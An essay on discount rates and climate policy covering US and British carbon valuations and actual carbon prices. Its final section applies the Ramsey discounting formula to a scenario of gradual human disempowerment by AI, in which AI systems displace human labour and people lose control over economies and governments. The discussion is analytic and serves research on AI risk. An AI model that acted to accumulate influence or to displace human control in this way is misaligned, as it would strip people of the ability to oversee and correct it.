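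Whether to count worldwide or only domestic damage is a separate choice from how much weight to give future people. An official could weigh all generations equally and still ignore a flood in Bangladesh. If every country counted only domestic damage, official estimates of the harm from emissions would incorporate the free-rider problem.

Supporters of the domestic figure replied that American regulations normally consider effects on Americans, and that comparing worldwide benefits with costs paid only by Americans was misleading. Under Circular A-4, agencies are supposed to focus on domestic effects and report foreign ones separately. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon had departed from this practice in 2010 because no country can solve climate change alone and the United States was asking others to cut their emissions too. The group also warned that the domestic share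 of damage was hard to estimate. It was 7–10% in one model and 23% if worldwide damage was divided in proportion to economic output, and neither figure included harm that reaches Americans through migration or instability abroad.

The change in scope was enough to reverse the result for at least one rule. According to Resources for the Future's *Hazy Treatment of Health Benefits*, repealing a methane emissions rule showed a net gain when the domestic value was used. The discount rate affects the estimated cost of methane emissions less than that of carbon dioxide emissions, because methane leaves the air sooner and does most of its damage early.

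### The official value after 2017

The official value of a ton emitted in 2020 has changed with each administration. The figures below are in the dollars of different years, but inflation explains little of the variation.

| Guidance | Value of a ton emitted in 2020 | Discount rate | Damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2010 | $26 | 3% | Worldwide |
| Obama, after revisions | $45 | 3% | Worldwide |
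| Trump, 2017 | $1 to $6 | 7% and 3% | United States |
| Biden, 2021 | $51 | 3% | Worldwide |
| Biden, 2023 | $190 | 2% | Worldwide |
| Trump, 2025 | none | | |

The journalist Chris Mooney reported the range of $1 to $6 when the EPA published its analysis of the repeal. Aldy and Stavins give a range of $1 to $3 for the values agencies used in the following years. The rise under Obama came from new versions of the models, while the discount rate stayed at 3%. The discount rate contributed more to the rise under Biden, since the lower rate accounts for most of the similar increase in Rennert and colleagues' model.

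The White House also revised Circular A-4 in November 2023. The new default discount rate for future consumption was 2%, up from 1.7% in the draft (Xie, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). Two months earlier, Biden had told agencies to consider the social cost of carbon in budgets, purchasing and environmental reviews, extending its use well beyond regulation.

Trump reversed this on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, with an executive order that disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. Nine days later the Department of Transportation stopped using the value and returned to the 2003 version of Circular A-4, as the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law reported in *DOT Halts Use of Social Cost of Carbon*. In May, Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews federal regulations, issued instructions to all agencies in *Guidance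 Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark 2025).

Clark's guidance appears to remain in force in late 2026. It leaves the government with no common value for carbon and says agencies should consider emissions only as far as a statute plainly requires. If court rulings require an agency to estimate emissions, the agency should report them in tons, not dollars. Clark expected agencies to need a dollar value in "few to none" of their decisions. When they do need one, they should follow the 2003 manual, with its rates of 3% and 7%, and normally count only domestic damage. The Office of Management and Budget's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) sets other rates through December 2026 for purposes such as lease-or-buy decisions, but they do not apply to regulation.

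Clark justified the change by listing eight uncertainties in the estimates. The first was whether human emissions were changing the climate at all, and the last was the discount rate. The Ninth Circuit had rejected a similar argument from uncertainty in 2008. Clark advised agencies bound by such a ruling to ask the Justice Department about a doctrine that sometimes lets the government decline to follow appeals court precedents.

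There are also fewer climate rules left to analyse. In June 2025 the EPA proposed to repeal Biden's limits on power station emissions and put no price on the resulting damage, as Chemnick (2025) reported in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*. Law360's *Top Enviro Policy Developments From The First Half Of 2026* (2026) lists the repeal of a key rule underlying federal climate regulation. If the courts uphold these repeals, there will be few federal climate rules for the discount rate to influence.

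### Britain's target-based values

British officials at first valued carbon by the damage it did. A study for the British government, quoted by the Ninth Circuit, recommended £55 per ton of carbon, or £15 per ton of carbon dioxide. In 2007 the government adopted a value of about £25 per ton of carbon dioxide derived from Stern's review, so his near-zero δ briefly had a direct effect on British policy appraisal.

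In 2009 the Department of Energy and Climate Change stopped basing its carbon price on estimates of damage and began setting it high enough to meet the country's emissions targets. For sectors outside the European emissions market, the price was £60 per ton in 2020, rising to £70 in 2030 and £200 in 2050. Parliament later tightened the 2050 target to net zero, and in 2021 officials raised the value for 2020 to £241, roughly three times the old figure after inflation, without needing a lower discount rate.

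British officials still discount costs and emissions cuts according to when they occur, but they no longer use the discount rate to value the damage that each ton does over the following centuries. The Treasury's 2003 schedule starts at 3.5% and falls to 3% after 30 years, 2.5% after 75 and eventually 1%. Discounted to 2009, the £200 value of a ton saved in 2050 was about £51 at these rates and would have been £113 at Stern's 1.4%. That twofold difference could affect whether a long-lived investment such as home insulation passes a cost-benefit test, but it is much smaller than the differences in the American carbon values.

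The Treasury calculates its starting rate with the Ramsey formula, adding 1.5% for time preference and the risk of catastrophe to growth of 2% multiplied by an η of 1. In a 2021 review of environmental discounting, the Treasury decided against a separate, lower rate for environmental effects. It favoured raising the value of environmental goods over time as they become scarcer, the approach Hoel and Sterner worked out in 2006.

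### Whether governments choose the rate to suit the policy

The sequence of events in 2017 suggests that the Trump administration's opposition to climate policy explains its high discount rate, rather than the reverse. Trump had already promised to remove limits on fossil fuels when he ordered agencies to return to the 3% and 7% rates as part of a programme to promote domestic energy. The EPA then used those rates to assess a repeal that it justified on legal grounds.

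The 7% rate had been in the manual since 2003, however, so nobody invented it for the purpose. Applying it to damage over centuries was the weak point, because the same manual suggested that agencies consider lower rates for effects on later generations and cited estimates of 1% to 3%.

Critics make the same accusation against Democratic administrations. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, argued that the official estimates could be manipulated and rested on assumptions that inflated them to justify strict regulation. Interest groups have favoured rates that suit their aims. The Congressional Research Service found that environmental groups generally recommended low or declining rates, while industry groups preferred rates such as 7%.

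But the 2% rate had support from outside the Biden administration. It was the median recommendation in Drupp and colleagues' survey of specialists, and in January 2017 Obama's economic advisers had concluded from falling interest rates that the 3% rate should be lowered to "at most 2 percent". If the Obama administration had wanted the highest defensible figure, its working group would not have kept 3% as its central rate, because 2.5% would have raised the social cost of carbon by almost two thirds.

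A better test would be whether a government that supports climate policy raises the official discount rate now that interest rates have risen again. If interest rates stay near their present level, a government that follows the reasoning used to lower the discount rate to 2% would eventually have to raise it, even though this would weaken the case for strict rules.

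## Actual carbon prices compared with what the models recommended

Around 2015, the average carbon price across all the world's emissions was about $1 per ton of carbon dioxide. Nordhaus's 2007 version of DICE put the optimal price for 2015 at about $11.50 in 2015 dollars, or about $119 with Stern's parameters. Governments as a group charged far less than Nordhaus, the leading gradualist, advised, so they can hardly have been following his advice.

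### The average price across all emissions

Governments price emissions directly through either a carbon tax or an emissions trading system, which limits total emissions and lets companies buy and sell permits. Most schemes cover only certain fuels or industries, so a country can have a high carbon price while many of its emissions are not priced.

The World Bank's *Carbon Pricing Watch 2016* found that carbon taxes and permit schemes covered about 7 billion tons a year, or 13% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, up from 4% in 2006. The taxes and permits were worth just under $50 billion, or about $7 per covered ton. Averaged over all 54 billion tons the world emitted, that is $0.93 per ton. The total value had hardly changed since 2015, so the average for that year was also roughly $1.

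Very few emissions were priced close to the level Nordhaus recommended. About three quarters of the emissions covered by a carbon price were priced below $10 a ton, and only about 3% of the world's emissions were priced above that. Permits in the European Union's trading system cost about $6 a ton. Sweden's carbon tax, at $137 a ton, was the only carbon price in the world above Stern's.

The average has risen since then. Agnolucci, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Total Carbon Pricing*, put it at $3 in 2021, the year China opened a national trading system. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) puts the current average price on covered emissions at nearly $21 a ton.

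| | Share of emissions covered | Average price of covered emissions | Average price of all emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13% | $7 | $0.90 |
| 2021 | about 25% | about $12 | $3 |
| 2026 | 29% | $21 | $6 |

*Cutting Emissions, Securing Energy* (Black, Benedek and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gives a slightly lower recent average of $5 a ton. A price that low has little effect on what people buy. It adds less than 1% to the price of petrol, as Ritchie and Rosado (2026) calculate in *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions*.

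Nordhaus's recommended price has risen too. His 2007 ramp reaches about $21 in 2026, adjusted for inflation, if it climbs steadily between its 2015 and 2050 values. His latest model, DICE-2023, implies roughly $77 for 2026 in current dollars. Governments now charge about the 2007 recommendation for the emissions they price, but the other 71% have no direct price. The world average across all emissions is about a thirteenth of the DICE-2023 figure, much the same fraction as in 2015.

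### Fuel taxes, subsidies and free permits

Fuel taxes also make emissions more expensive. A tax of 23 cents on a litre of petrol costs a driver as much as a carbon price of $100 a ton. Agnolucci and colleagues added fuel taxes to direct carbon prices in 142 countries and subtracted fuel subsidies. Direct prices made up 13% of the world total in 2021, which implies a total of about $23 a ton. *Not Yet on Track to Net Zero* (Black, Parry and colleagues, 2021) gives a lower total of $12 a ton for 2020, made up of a $3 direct price and $9 in energy taxes.

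By these measures, governments seem to have charged roughly what Nordhaus advised, or more, but the direct price is the better comparison because his carbon price is an addition to existing fuel taxes. DICE starts from actual emissions, which already reflect the effect of those taxes on fuel use. Most fuel taxes are also older than climate policy, and governments introduced them to raise revenue, pay for roads or reduce oil imports. Agnolucci and colleagues found that the total price in 2021 was not much higher than in 1994, when the United Nations climate convention took effect.

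Fuel taxes also fall mainly on road transport. In the 79 countries covered by the OECD's *Effective Carbon Rates 2025*, coal produces 46% of the carbon dioxide from energy use. Taxes on coal average about €4 a ton where they apply, compared with €97 for fuel taxes on road transport. In 2020 about two thirds of the world's emissions had no price of either kind, and subsidies gave another 15% a negative price. A uniform price of $11.50 would have had its largest effect on coal, which fuel taxes barely affect.

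Governments sometimes cut fuel taxes when they introduce a carbon tax, as Sweden did in 1991 and Uruguay did in 2022. The new tax then raises the cost of emissions by less than its rate suggests.

Many trading systems give companies some of their permits free. *Global carbon accounts 2025*, from the French research institute I4CE, estimates that 28% of the world's emissions carry a price, but only 6% do after subtracting free permits, exemptions and tax reductions. Free permits greatly reduce what companies pay, but they have less effect on the incentive to cut emissions, because a company can usually sell the permits it doesn't need. Nordhaus's recommended price is the cost of emitting one more ton, so the market price of a permit is the right figure to compare with it.

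### Dividing the shortfall

Nordhaus's carbon prices for 2015 were $9.50 at his own parameters and $98 at Stern's, both in 2005 dollars. American consumer prices rose by about 21% over the following decade, so the two carbon prices were $11.50 and $119 in 2015 dollars. The world average of $1 was therefore $118 below the price at Stern's parameters. Part of that gap lies below Nordhaus's price and part above it, and the size of each part depends on how we measure the gap.

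| Measure | Actual | Nordhaus | Stern's parameters | Share of shortfall below Nordhaus | Share above Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in dollars | $1 | $11.50 | $119 | 9% | 91% |
| Ratio of prices | 1 | 11.5 | 119 | 51% | 49% |
| Emissions cut in DICE | about 3.5% | 14% | 53% | 21% | 79% |

The actual carbon price would have to rise 11.5-fold to reach Nordhaus's price and then about tenfold again to reach Stern's. The two increases are almost equal as ratios, but in dollars the second makes up nearly all of the gap between the actual price and Stern's.

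The third measure is probably the most useful, since the purpose of a carbon price is to cut emissions. The first cuts are cheap and later ones cost more, so the first $10 of a carbon price reduces emissions much more than the last $10. The cuts of 14% and 53% come from Nordhaus's model runs. Extending the same relationship down to $1 gives a cut of about 3.5%, so the gap between $1 and his price accounts for a fifth of the shortfall. This estimate is generous to governments because it assumes a uniform price of $1, whereas a price of $7 on 13% of emissions would cut only about 1.4% of the total.

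Nordhaus's advice cannot explain why actual carbon prices were below $11.50, the price he recommended. His earlier work cannot explain such low prices either. The optimal price in his 2000 book with Boyer started at $2.40, or about $2.90 in 2015 dollars, and the world average in 2015 was only about a third of that.

Discounting could explain at most the part of the gap above Nordhaus's price, and it may explain much less. Some obstacle kept the average price at $1 when even gradualists recommended more than ten times as much. If that obstacle would have stopped governments from charging $11.50 whatever economists said, it would also have stopped them from charging $119, so different advice would not have raised the price.

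Because these are averages, the discounting explanation could still hold for particular countries. The best candidates are governments that charged about what Nordhaus advised and no more. In 2016 California and Québec charged $13, Alberta $15 and South Korea $16. To blame discounting, a historian would have to show that officials in these places considered a much higher price and rejected it because of Nordhaus's ramp or a similar estimate.

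### Whether gradualist advice made weak policy respectable

A defender of the discounting explanation can reply that advice influences governments even when they don't follow it. If a famous economist recommends starting with a low price, a minister who does almost nothing seems to fall only slightly short. If economists had agreed on $119, the same inaction would have looked reckless. Campaigners might then have demanded more, and a compromise with their opponents might have produced a higher price.

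If politicians usually deliver about a twelfth of the carbon price that economists recommend, then recommending Stern's price would have made the average price in 2015 about $10 instead of $1. On this assumption, gradualist advice reduced the actual price about tenfold, even though no government followed it.

Carbon prices since 2015 offer this theory some support. In 2017 the commission led by Stern and Stiglitz recommended $40 to $80 a ton by 2020 and $50 to $100 by 2030. The world average has since risen to $5 or $6, again roughly a twelfth of the recommended price. But much of the increase in the share of emissions covered by a carbon price came from China's trading system, which Xi Jinping had announced in September 2015, before the commission existed.

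The United States provides stronger evidence against the theory. Its official social cost of carbon has ranged from $1 to $190 a ton, yet the country has never had a national carbon price. A government that charged a fixed fraction of the official figure would have introduced a price and changed it as the figure changed.

Governments have also had little reason to cite the ramp since they adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, because the agreement's limit of well below 2 °C is much lower than the warming Nordhaus's best path allowed. Black and colleagues estimate that limiting warming to between 1.85 °C and 2 °C would take measures equivalent to a world carbon price of $75 to $125 by 2035. The targets that countries had submitted by October 2025 would cut emissions by only 7% between 2019 and 2035, far less than the 30% needed for 1.85 °C.

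The effect may have been larger before 2015, when no such agreement existed. Several kinds of evidence could reveal it:

- Cabinet papers might show ministers lowering a planned carbon tax after reading an estimate of the optimal price.
- Voting records might show that legislators who cited gradualist economists against a strict bill later voted for a modest carbon tax. If they opposed the modest tax as well, the economics was probably an excuse.
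- An experiment could tell some legislators or voters that economists recommend $10 a ton and tell others $100, then ask each group what price it would support. A large difference would show that expert figures change what people consider reasonable.

The American debates of the 1990s and 2000s fit the view that discounting was an excuse for delay better than the view that it caused the delay. Senators who opposed emissions limits mostly cited the oil industry's cost studies, and the Senate rejected a modest energy tax as well as strict limits. Nordhaus's work may have raised carbon prices in some places, since he helped persuade economists and officials that emissions should have a price.

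### Free-riding, organised opposition and elections

Free-riding could produce a price of about $1 even if economists had no influence on policy. A country that considers only its own interests ignores the damage its emissions do elsewhere. If it bears a tenth of the world's damage, it will charge a tenth of the price that would be best for the world, or $1.15 when that price is $11.50.

With Stern's parameters, the same country would charge about $12 if it ignored damage to other countries, so a high discount rate and free-riding could each have lowered the price by a factor of about ten. But they could have had this effect only if governments set carbon prices by calculating discounted damage, and few did.

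Free-riding predicts the average carbon price well, but it does not predict which countries charge the most. It implies that small countries should have the lowest prices, because they bear the smallest share of the damage. In 2016, however, Sweden, Switzerland and Finland had the highest carbon taxes, while the United States, the world's largest economy, had no national price. Domestic politics must explain much of this difference.

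Agnolucci and colleagues found that over the five years to 2021, countries that export oil and gas charged less for emissions than countries that import them, counting fuel taxes and subsidies as well as direct carbon prices. This is what one would expect if fuel producers influence policy.

| | Net importers of oil and gas | Net exporters |
|---|---|---|
| Richer countries | $42 | $25 |
| Poorer countries | $10 | −$25 |

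Fuel-exporting countries have lower carbon prices at both income levels, so wealth alone doesn't explain the difference. Lobbying may not be the only reason. Citizens of oil-producing countries often expect cheap fuel, and taxing imported fuel lets a government raise money while relying less on foreign suppliers.

Elections put more direct pressure on governments, because voters notice fuel prices immediately. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and abolished it in 2014, after the opposition won an election on a promise to repeal it. Canada ended its federal fuel charge in April 2025, which was a major reason carbon tax revenue worldwide fell by 20% that year, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*.

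Governments reacted in a similar way when energy prices rose after the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Agnolucci and colleagues report that energy subsidies grew from about $150 billion in 2020 to about $700 billion in 2022. Ministers were trying to protect households from that year's high bills, and no long-term discount rate would have made much difference to their decision.

The political scientist Jared Finnegan has compared rich democracies to explain why some are more willing than others to impose short-term costs for long-term benefits. He emphasizes two institutions. The first is proportional representation, under which a small loss of votes is less likely to remove a government from power, so it can take more risks. The second is regular negotiation between government, business and unions, through which governments can compensate the groups that would lose from a policy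 and so reduce their opposition.

The early carbon taxes fit this account. Finland introduced one in 1990, Sweden and Norway in 1991, and Denmark in 1992. All four countries have proportional representation and a tradition of such negotiations. Australia and Canada, which reversed their policies, elect their lower houses in single-member districts, where a small swing in votes can change the government. Britain also has single-member districts, but it passed a strong climate law with support from all the main parties. The Nordic countries already had high taxes, which may also have made a new one easier to accept.

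### Whether countries with lower discount rates acted sooner

In the most obvious comparisons, countries with low official discount rates did not act first on climate, as they should have if high rates held policy back. New Zealand used 10% for most public projects in the mid-2000s and started an emissions trading system in 2008. The United States has allowed 3% since 2003 and still has no national carbon price. The Nordic carbon taxes came long before Stern's review, and Finland's and Sweden's also came before Cline's 1992 book.

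Britain better supports the idea that discount rates explain delayed climate policy, because the Treasury lowered its discount rate to 3.5% in 2003, five years before Parliament passed the Climate Change Act. But Britain joined the EU Emissions Trading System in 2005, and power companies in every member country paid the same permit price regardless of their own treasury's discount rate.

These are only a few countries, and they differ in many other ways. A better test would be to collect the official discount rates of several dozen countries since 1990 and check whether carbon prices rose after a rate fell, controlling for incomes, fuel exports and electoral systems. It would also have to account for governments that choose a discount rate to suit their policy.

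### Policies other than carbon prices

Governments also cut emissions with fuel economy standards, subsidies for wind and solar power, and limits on coal plants. A country with no carbon price can therefore do more to cut emissions than one with a low price, and the world average carbon price of $1 understates what governments did.

One way to include these policies is to divide the cost of each by the emissions it prevents, but this makes an expensive policy look ambitious even if it achieves little. Agnolucci and colleagues note that support for electric cars can cost several hundred dollars per ton of carbon dioxide avoided. Such support may still be worthwhile if it makes later cars cheaper, but it doesn't mean that the government values avoiding a ton that much.

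A more useful measure is the carbon price that would have cut emissions by the same amount. In DICE, Nordhaus's price for 2015 cuts emissions by 14% compared with no policy. To match his advice, the other policies would have had to prevent about a tenth of the world's emissions by 2015. Some countries may have cut their own emissions by that proportion, particularly in Europe, where governments combined carbon prices with large subsidies for renewable energy.

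Across the world as a whole, other policies probably did not make up for the missing carbon price. Black and colleagues find that emissions have kept rising since 2015 at the same rate as in earlier decades, with carbon dioxide reaching about 39 billion tons in 2024. If other policies had made up for the missing price, this growth should have slowed noticeably, unless emissions would otherwise have grown much faster than before. Fast growth in Asia could have hidden some of the effect of climate policy, so the trend alone can't prove that governments fell short of the ramp the models recommended.

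## Applying the discounting formula to a gradual loss of human influence to AI

Some researchers think people could lose much of their influence over society to AI within decades. Discounting reduces the present value of a loss that soon much less than that of climate damage a century away, unless the loss is permanent. The calculations in this section apply the Ramsey equation, r = δ + ηg, to invented losses and are only illustrative.

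### The gradual disempowerment hypothesis

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today, partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people. In the United States, pay for labour amounts to about 60% of output and consumer spending to about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have a reason to educate their citizens and avoid provoking them.

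If AI can do most of this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that keep people in charge will fall behind those that do not. Workers then lose their wages and so their power as consumers. Governments collect most of their revenue from AI profits and can keep order with machines that always obey. Losses in one area also speed up losses in others, since companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income can also backfire, because it makes people dependent on a state that no longer needs their labor or taxes.

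Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich and may get richer, but control a shrinking share of the economy and make few of the important decisions. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to afford necessities because AI operations outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of human influence "effectively irreversible" and think it could end in extinction. In their simplified model, wages rise at first and collapse shortly before automation is complete, so early prosperity would not reliably predict later prosperity.

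Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, reply that this account underrates democratic institutions. Voters do not want to starve, so they would demand redistribution, and people who receive a large share of AI's output would remain its main customers. They also reject a comparison with oil states, where oil revenue lets governments neglect their citizens. The theory behind that comparison concerns income from abroad that only a few citizens help to earn, usually from state-owned oil. A government that taxes privately owned AI would still depend on the owners for revenue. If a single company owned all the AI, a majority could vote to expropriate it.

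This reply is convincing where elections still decide who governs and officials carry out voters' decisions. It is weaker against the claim that AI would undermine those conditions, because a vote to expropriate a company achieves nothing if officials ignore it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds to scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues, in which every feedback loop makes the loss worse and people hardly resist. He expects organised opposition, serious conflict and different outcomes in different countries. His historical examples are mixed, since the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12 did not stop mechanisation. But even resistance that fails to prevent the loss might later help people win their influence back.

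### A loss twenty years away

If AI causes a single loss of $1,000 in 20 years, the loss has a present value of $757 at Stern's 1.4% discount rate and $343 at Nordhaus's 5.5%. Stern's rate therefore gives a value roughly twice as high as Nordhaus's, compared with roughly fifty times as high for a loss 100 years away.

A measure that costs $100 today and prevents this loss easily passes a cost-benefit test at both rates. At 5.5%, it would still pass if the loss had only a 30% chance of happening. For a harm this near in time, disagreement about whether it will happen can easily matter more than the choice between Stern's rate and Nordhaus's.

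### A loss that never ends

The dispute returns if the harm is permanent. Suppose people lose a fixed share of their consumption every year, starting in 20 years. As with Nordhaus's wrinkle, only δ reduces the value of later losses under Stern's parameters. If the loss never ends, its present value is

(1 ÷ 0.001) × e^(−0.001 × 20) = 980

which means that it is as bad as 980 years' worth of the same loss at today's level of consumption. With Nordhaus's parameters, the 0.001 becomes 0.035 and the answer is 14.

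| How long the loss lasts | Stern's parameters | Nordhaus's parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.8 years' worth | 4.2 years' worth | 2 |
| 50 years | 48 | 12 | 4 |
| for ever | 980 | 14 | 69 |

Losses more than a century from now make up over 90% of Stern's 980, but only 6% of Nordhaus's 14. Stern's total is therefore very sensitive to the chance of recovery. A 1% chance each year that people regain what they lost would reduce Stern's total from 980 to 89, and Nordhaus's only from 14 to 11.

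It is hard to say when a loss of influence counts as permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes that it does when people have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic means of restoring it. Delegating decisions to AI does not meet this test as long as people can still change the AI's goals or take the decisions back. But a loss can meet the test even if people keep formal authority, because a parliament could go on voting after its votes had stopped affecting anything.

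### Growth, and whose consumption counts

AI might make the economy grow much faster, which would raise the discount rate through ηg. With Nordhaus's δ of 1.5% and η of 2, growth of 10% a year gives a discount rate of 21.5%. Stern's parameters give 10.1%, almost twice Nordhaus's usual rate, so a near-zero δ no longer keeps the discount rate low.

But ordinary people may not consume more even if the economy grows fast. If their consumption falls by 2% a year, the same equation with Nordhaus's parameters gives a negative discount rate for them.

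| Yearly growth of consumption | Discount rate (δ = 1.5%, η = 2) | Present value of a $1,000 loss in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.5% | $20 |
| 2% | 5.5% | $343 |
| −2% | −2.5% | $1,659 |

Both extremes could occur in the same economy. If ordinary people start with 60% of all consumption, and total consumption grows by 10% a year while theirs shrinks by 2%, they have 6% of the total after 20 years. An analyst who used average growth would value a $1,000 loss to them in that year at $20 today, on the grounds that people will be rich by then. But these people would be poorer than they are today, so a dollar would matter more to them.

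A small version of this problem already exists. *Discounting and the representative median agent* (Emmerling, Groom and Wettingfeld, 2017) replaces average income growth in the Ramsey equation with median income growth. With an inequality aversion of 2, this lowers the British and American discount rates by one percentage point. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Intragenerational Inequality and Economic Uncertainty* (van der Ploeg, Groom and Emmerling, 2023) finds that the social cost of carbon is lower when growth reduces inequality within a generation. By the same logic, growth that widens inequality should raise the value of preventing future harm.

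AI could considerably widen the gap between average and median incomes. The economist Thomas Piketty predicted that inequality will keep rising unless governments redistribute heavily. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell writes that he thinks Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. In the past, capital and labor were complements. Extra hammers are worth little without workers to use them, and they make the available workers more valuable. If machines can do the workers' part as well, more capital need not raise wages.

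Redistribution could keep ordinary people's consumption growing, as Goldstein and Salib expect. The high discount rate would then be appropriate for people's financial losses. But the Ramsey equation would account for their rising consumption and not their loss of control, so relative disempowerment would count as an improvement.

### Extinction risk that policy can change

Stern could take the extinction risk behind his δ as given, since a carbon tax does not affect whether a meteorite strikes, but with AI, the policy under discussion might change the risk.

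In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) treat extinction risk as a reason for impatience. In their model, someone who cares only about their own life discounts the future for both the risk of dying and the risk of human extinction. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves, in a population of constant size, discounts only for extinction, because births make up for individual deaths. If people come to think extinction is more likely, they discount the future more heavily and have less reason to invest in it, including in preventing extinction.

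If the yearly extinction risk is 1% instead of 0.1%, and δ rises to match, the permanent loss in the earlier example falls from 980 years' worth to 82 under Stern's other parameters. The formula would therefore seem to justify less concern about the future when extinction is more likely.

Growiec and Prettner note an exception for policies that people believe will reduce the risk itself. A policy that lowered the yearly risk from 1% to 0.1% would raise humanity's chance of surviving a century from 37% to 90%, and its expected future from about 100 years to about 1,000. An analyst who applies one fixed δ to the futures with and without the policy misses this benefit. The right method is to calculate each future's welfare using its own odds of survival and compare the totals. That comparison also requires a judgment about how good it is for future people to exist, which the Ramsey equation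 does not provide.

Disempowerment need not involve extinction, however, and Growiec and Prettner model only cases where nobody survives. People who have lost their influence can still be happy or miserable, so adding the risk of disempowerment to δ would treat them as if they did not exist and leave out the harm the analyst is trying to value.

### Whether money can measure lost influence

Political influence has no market price, so an analyst would have to estimate one and decide how it changes as people get richer. Suppose that having a say in government adds the same amount to a person's welfare at any income. Growth makes each extra dollar less valuable, so the price of influence in dollars rises by ηg a year. This cancels the discount for wealth and leaves only δ:

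effective rate = δ + ηg − ηg = δ

If the growth term drops out of the discounting formula, only pure time preference (δ) reduces the value of a future loss. This is a special case of Hoel and Sterner's result for environmental goods that become scarcer. Under this assumption, a loss of human influence a century away keeps 90% of its value with Stern's δ and 23% with Nordhaus's. Stern and Nordhaus would then disagree only about δ, which accounts for about a third of the gap between their usual discount rates.

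Some evidence supports the assumption. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2026), in *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*, surveyed people in eight countries, about 2,000 in most of them. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary societies that differed in the respondent's own income, public safety, free elections and other features. Free elections affected their choices about equally at all the incomes offered, while extra income mattered less to people who already had more. The money needed to make up for losing free elections therefore rose with income.

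An earlier experiment suggests a slower rise. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, found that people in Brazil, France and the United States would give up free elections only if their incomes roughly tripled. Adjusted for local prices, the extra income required was $2,141 a month in Brazil and $13,165 in the United States. Average income was nearly five times as high in the United States, and the price of giving up elections was about six times as high. If the two populations had the same tastes and η were 2, that price should have been 22 times as high. A price that rises only slightly faster than income would lower Nordhaus's 5.5% discount rate to about 3%, instead of 1.5%. Comparing two countries with different histories cannot settle the matter, but it gives a reason not to assume the larger reduction.

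There is also no single world price for elections. In the 2026 experiment, the average American would give up elections for extra income of about twice the national average, while the average respondent in urban China would do so for about a quarter of the national average. Other estimates in the paper are somewhat higher for both. Differences between countries accounted for over half of the explained variation in how much individuals valued elections, compared with about a quarter for income and safety. A global figure would have to combine these answers and would leave out everyone not yet born.

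The surveys also measure something narrower than influence. Respondents compared societies with and without free elections, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about elections that continue but no longer determine what the state does.

Money can replace some influence, since most people would accept some sum for it. But people need influence to keep the money. Goldstein and Salib describe a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which the rich promise payments to the poor to avoid a revolution. The poor have no reason to believe the promise, because the rich can stop paying once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible. On this reasoning, someone who gives up political power in return for a guaranteed income may lose the income too. Shares in AI companies carry a similar risk, since they are valuable only while courts and governments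 protect the owner's rights.

Different kinds of influence can also substitute for one another. A worker whose strike would no longer hurt an employer can still vote for a government that regulates the company. Losing one kind of influence may therefore do modest harm, while losing the last one could be disastrous. A price based on small losses would badly understate the harm from losing all influence.

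Influence also differs from nature in that when one group loses it, another usually gains it. Nobody gains a species that dies out, but the power citizens lose may pass to officials, company owners or AI systems. Anyone valuing the loss has to decide whether those gains offset any of it. If an official's additional power counted as much as the power citizens lost, the valuation might show no net loss from a dictatorship.

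*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes an objective for AI systems that uses no monetary values and measures a person's power by how many different goals the person could achieve. Someone who can reliably achieve any one of eight goals has three bits of power, and someone who can choose among only four has two. The formula gives most weight to the people with the least power, and some losses to one person cannot be offset by any gain to another who started with equal power. This prevents a powerful official's gains from cancelling everyone else's losses. But the formula still needs a discount factor for power in later years, so measuring power instead of money still requires deciding how much the future should count.

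### The case for waiting

Restricting AI early would also disadvantage future people, because AI could raise incomes and improve medicine, and restrictions would delay those benefits. Goldstein and Salib point out that growth of 3% a year makes an economy roughly 360 times larger in 200 years, so a policy that slowed growth for long would forgo a great deal of income. If incomes rise, early restrictions also require poorer people to make sacrifices for richer ones, and the term ηg gives less weight to the benefits of restriction for that reason.

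Later governments may also know more. Goldstein and Salib argue that voters need not identify the best policy in advance, because they can remove a government when things go badly and try something else. They also expect AI to make it easier to measure the harm products do to third parties, which would help governments tax that harm accurately. A restriction adopted today might target the wrong systems or protect companies that are already dominant.

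These are good reasons to wait if later generations can still act on what they learn. A richer generation could pay for flood defences, but its wealth might not let it regain control of institutions that had stopped responding to it. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should introduce taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Goldstein and Salib would answer that voters supply this incentive as long as elections work. Waiting is therefore safest where people can clearly still reverse their decisions, and most dangerous where they might have no convincing evidence of a loss of influence until they find they cannot reverse them.

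How much the discount rate matters depends on whether the cost of a restriction is temporary or permanent. Suppose AI might permanently halve people's consumption starting 20 years from now, and a restriction adopted now would remove this risk. The table shows how likely the loss has to be for the restriction to be worthwhile.

| Cost of the restriction | Stern's parameters | Nordhaus's parameters |
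|---|---|---|
| 1% of consumption a year for 20 years | 0.03% | 1% |
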